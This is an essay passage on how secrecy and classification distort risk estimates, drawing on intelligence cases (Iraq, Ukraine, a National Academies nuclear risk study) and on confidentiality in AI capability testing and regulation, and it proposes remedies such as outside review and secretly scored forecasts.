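Giving secret estimates extra weight can distort a leader's overall estimate considerably. Suppose a leader has a public estimate of 10% and a secret one of 50%, and the two are equally well supported. Weighting them equally gives 30%, but giving the secret one three times as much weight gives 40%. The leader's advisers may also have had less chance to question the secret estimate's condition and evidence.

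Some extra trust in secrets is reasonable, because governments spend heavily to learn things they cannot find in a newspaper. But officials classify a report according to the harm its release could do, so a false report from a valuable informant receives the same classification as a true one.

Secrecy labels probably influence experienced officials too, though perhaps less than they influence participants in an experiment. The National Intelligence University (2023) describes a strong preference within the American agencies for classified over open information, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. By contrast, Parsons's *The Utility of Secret Intelligence in Secret-Intelligence Resistant Political and Bureaucratic Cultures* reports that analysts in some government departments gain little from secret intelligence, because they cannot show the resulting work to managers who lack clearances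 and their colleagues doubt that the secrets are worth the trouble. A minister in such a department might give a good secret estimate too little weight.

Leaks can also be selective. An agency may hold estimates of 5%, 20% and 50% for different conditions, and an official who leaks only the 50% estimate can alarm the public without saying anything false. Readers of the leaked 2022 estimate on Russian nuclear use could not know what other estimates existed.

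Anonymity can also make a message more persuasive. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, *Unnamed but Reassuring* found that messages from unnamed officials could increase support for covert action, compared with messages from named ones. The effect came from people's beliefs about whether the action would succeed, not from party loyalty. The experiments concerned support for covert action, not belief in a probability, so they are only indirect evidence about leaked estimates.

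### A study of nuclear risk in three versions

The National Academies study of nuclear risk is a more ordinary case than Iraq, since nobody has accused its committee of misleading the public. The committee received classified briefings over seven months, but only up to the SECRET level, so it warned that information critical to its conclusions might exist at higher levels. It also did not receive several important SECRET-level documents, including the classified versions of the National Defense Strategy and the Nuclear Posture Review.

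The committee published an abbreviated public version in 2023 and an expanded one in 2024. The chapter on risk analysis grew from six pages to thirteen. The expanded version adds findings and conclusions, and the committee had to renumber the rest. The 2023 version evidently had no gaps in its numbering from which readers could have seen that something was missing.

It is also unclear what kind of secrecy still applies. The National Academies described the 2023 text as the public version of "the classified report", but in the 2024 text the committee says the longer report contained Controlled Unclassified Information. The National Academies' *The Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) Program* defines this as information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect, which need not be a state secret. A reader cannot tell whether the material still omitted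 would help an enemy or merely falls under an administrative rule.

Outsiders can assess the committee's principles for good risk analysis and see which agencies briefed it, but they cannot judge the quality of Strategic Command's assessments of each nuclear adversary. The committee could not judge it either, and did not evaluate it. The Department of Homeland Security said that appropriate experts vet the results of its terrorism model, but the committee had no opportunity to confirm this.

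The National Academies committee accepted that Strategic Command should protect its sources and methods, but thought the command could share the general scope and method of its tool more widely so that other experts could review them. The committee also warned that this tool and the Homeland Security model might both be "underscrutinized" because other agencies paid them so little attention.

If each reader has an independent 20% chance of noticing a certain mistake, the chance that all of them miss it is about 33% with five readers and 1% with twenty. In practice, cleared readers often share training and assumptions, so adding more of them helps less than this calculation implies. Readers from outside that group may notice more.

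### Publishing intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

Secrecy is partly a choice. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials published blunt assessments of Russian intentions. In *Intelligence and War*, Rovner (2022) describes how they also released details of suspected Russian plans to manufacture a pretext for war, as a "prebuttal" of false claims Russia had not yet made.

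Outsiders could check part of the case that Russia would invade Ukraine. War on the Rocks' *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* describes commercial satellite images of the military build-up and phone videos of equipment moving west from Russia's far east. These sources could confirm that Russia was able to attack, but they were weaker evidence that Putin had decided to. On that question, the public still had to trust the intelligence agencies, and many people remembered the faulty intelligence about Iraq.

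The invasion proved the warning right within weeks. But officials had chosen to publish in a case where they were unusually sure, so the result does not show that publication usually works. If publication had persuaded Putin to call off the attack, the warning would have looked false and the agencies might have lost credibility.

Publishing intelligence also has drawbacks. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre on strategic communications, lists the exposure of sources and methods, countermeasures by adversaries, damaged credibility if the intelligence is wrong, and the risk of politicisation. An adversary who learns that a telephone is tapped will stop using it, which makes the next estimate worse.

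Publishing a conditional estimate can also change the probability it describes. If Washington had announced in 2022 that encircling a Russian army would create a 50% chance of nuclear use, Putin might have concluded that his nuclear threats were protecting his troops and made more threats. Such an estimate is sensitive even if the evidence behind it stays secret.

### State secrets and company secrets in AI testing

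Tests of dangerous AI capabilities involve both state classification and commercial confidentiality. Outside readers can easily confuse the two because they see only that a result is missing, but different people have the power to release it in each case.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of state secrecy. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explains that it leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic sees only part of the evidence on its own model and could not publish the classified details. Anthropic does not publish the results it receives either, so the public sees none of the evidence.

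Biology is different because much of the dangerous knowledge is published in scientific journals rather than classified by governments. Developers and test makers decide what to withhold. The makers of the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, do not publish all of its questions. They have good reason, since published questions could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. They can still share the questions privately, and other evaluators have tested models on them this way.

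A company that withholds evidence for commercial reasons usually also rates the risk itself. For example, while some of Anthropic's safeguards were not running, outsiders had no way to correct its risk rating of "low", even though no government secrets were involved.

Regulators may see more than the public does. Developers who sign the European code of practice send their full safety reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These developers publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. A European official may therefore have a probability and the reasoning behind it, while an official in another country has only the summary.

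California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, allows large developers to redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

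A redaction is much more useful to readers when the report describes what was removed. Removing the names of two pathogens leaves a risk estimate nearly intact, whereas removing the results of the only test with human participants should make readers much less confident in it. Giving the reason for a redaction also makes it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by claiming that it is dangerous.

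### What could reduce the distortion

The most obvious remedy is outside review by people with access to secrets, but both cases above show that cleared reviewers may still be denied relevant documents. The Senate committee could not read the Daily Briefs, and the National Academies committee could not read several strategy documents. If the organisation under review controls access, it can influence the conclusion by withholding documents. Reviewers should therefore choose what to ask for and publish a list of what they did not receive, as the National Academies committee partly did. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report, based in part on non-public material, suggests that AI companies can accept a critical review of this kind.

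Reviewers can also share the mistake they are supposed to catch. Most agencies believed in 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and another reviewer who started from that belief might well have approved the estimate. At least one reviewer should have to argue the opposite case.

Public summaries need a strict rule because good intentions are not enough. The rule could require whoever wrote each classified judgement, and anyone who dissented from it, to confirm in writing that the public sentence has the same condition, likelihood and confidence. Under that rule, the sentence on an Iraqi attack might have read: "Analysts have low confidence in judgements about when Iraq would use these weapons, but think it would attempt attacks on American territory if its leaders feared an attack that threatened their survival." If officials considered that too revealing, they would have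 had to leave out the subject entirely rather than publish the judgement without its condition.

Publishing only a summary is common. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, lists some full studies as available only on a secret government network and lists their executive summaries separately. Whoever summarizes a risk estimate could at least state how many findings were left out and whether any of them would change the conclusion.

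Setting a release date in advance would make the timing of disclosure depend less on politics. The Iraq documents came out only when a scandal or an archive willing to sue forced their release. When an agency writes an estimate, it could commit to releasing the judgements after, say, five years, unless an independent panel agrees to a delay. For AI, five years is too long to help anyone decide about a model, so a shorter period would be better for the probabilities. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, may never become safe to release.

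Agencies can also score estimates in secret and publish only the totals. Mandel and Barnes did nearly the same with the Canadian forecasts, showing how well calibrated the analysts were without revealing most of what they had predicted. An outside scorer should register every forecast before the outcome is known, because an agency that chose afterwards which forecasts to count could make almost any record look good. AI developers could register forecasts of test results and incidents in the same way.

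Scoring classified estimates in secret cannot test an estimate whose condition never occurs, but it would show how often the same analysts' conditions occur and how accurate their estimates are when they do. A leader who receives a classified estimate of 50% could then ask for the analysts' record without needing to know who their sources are.
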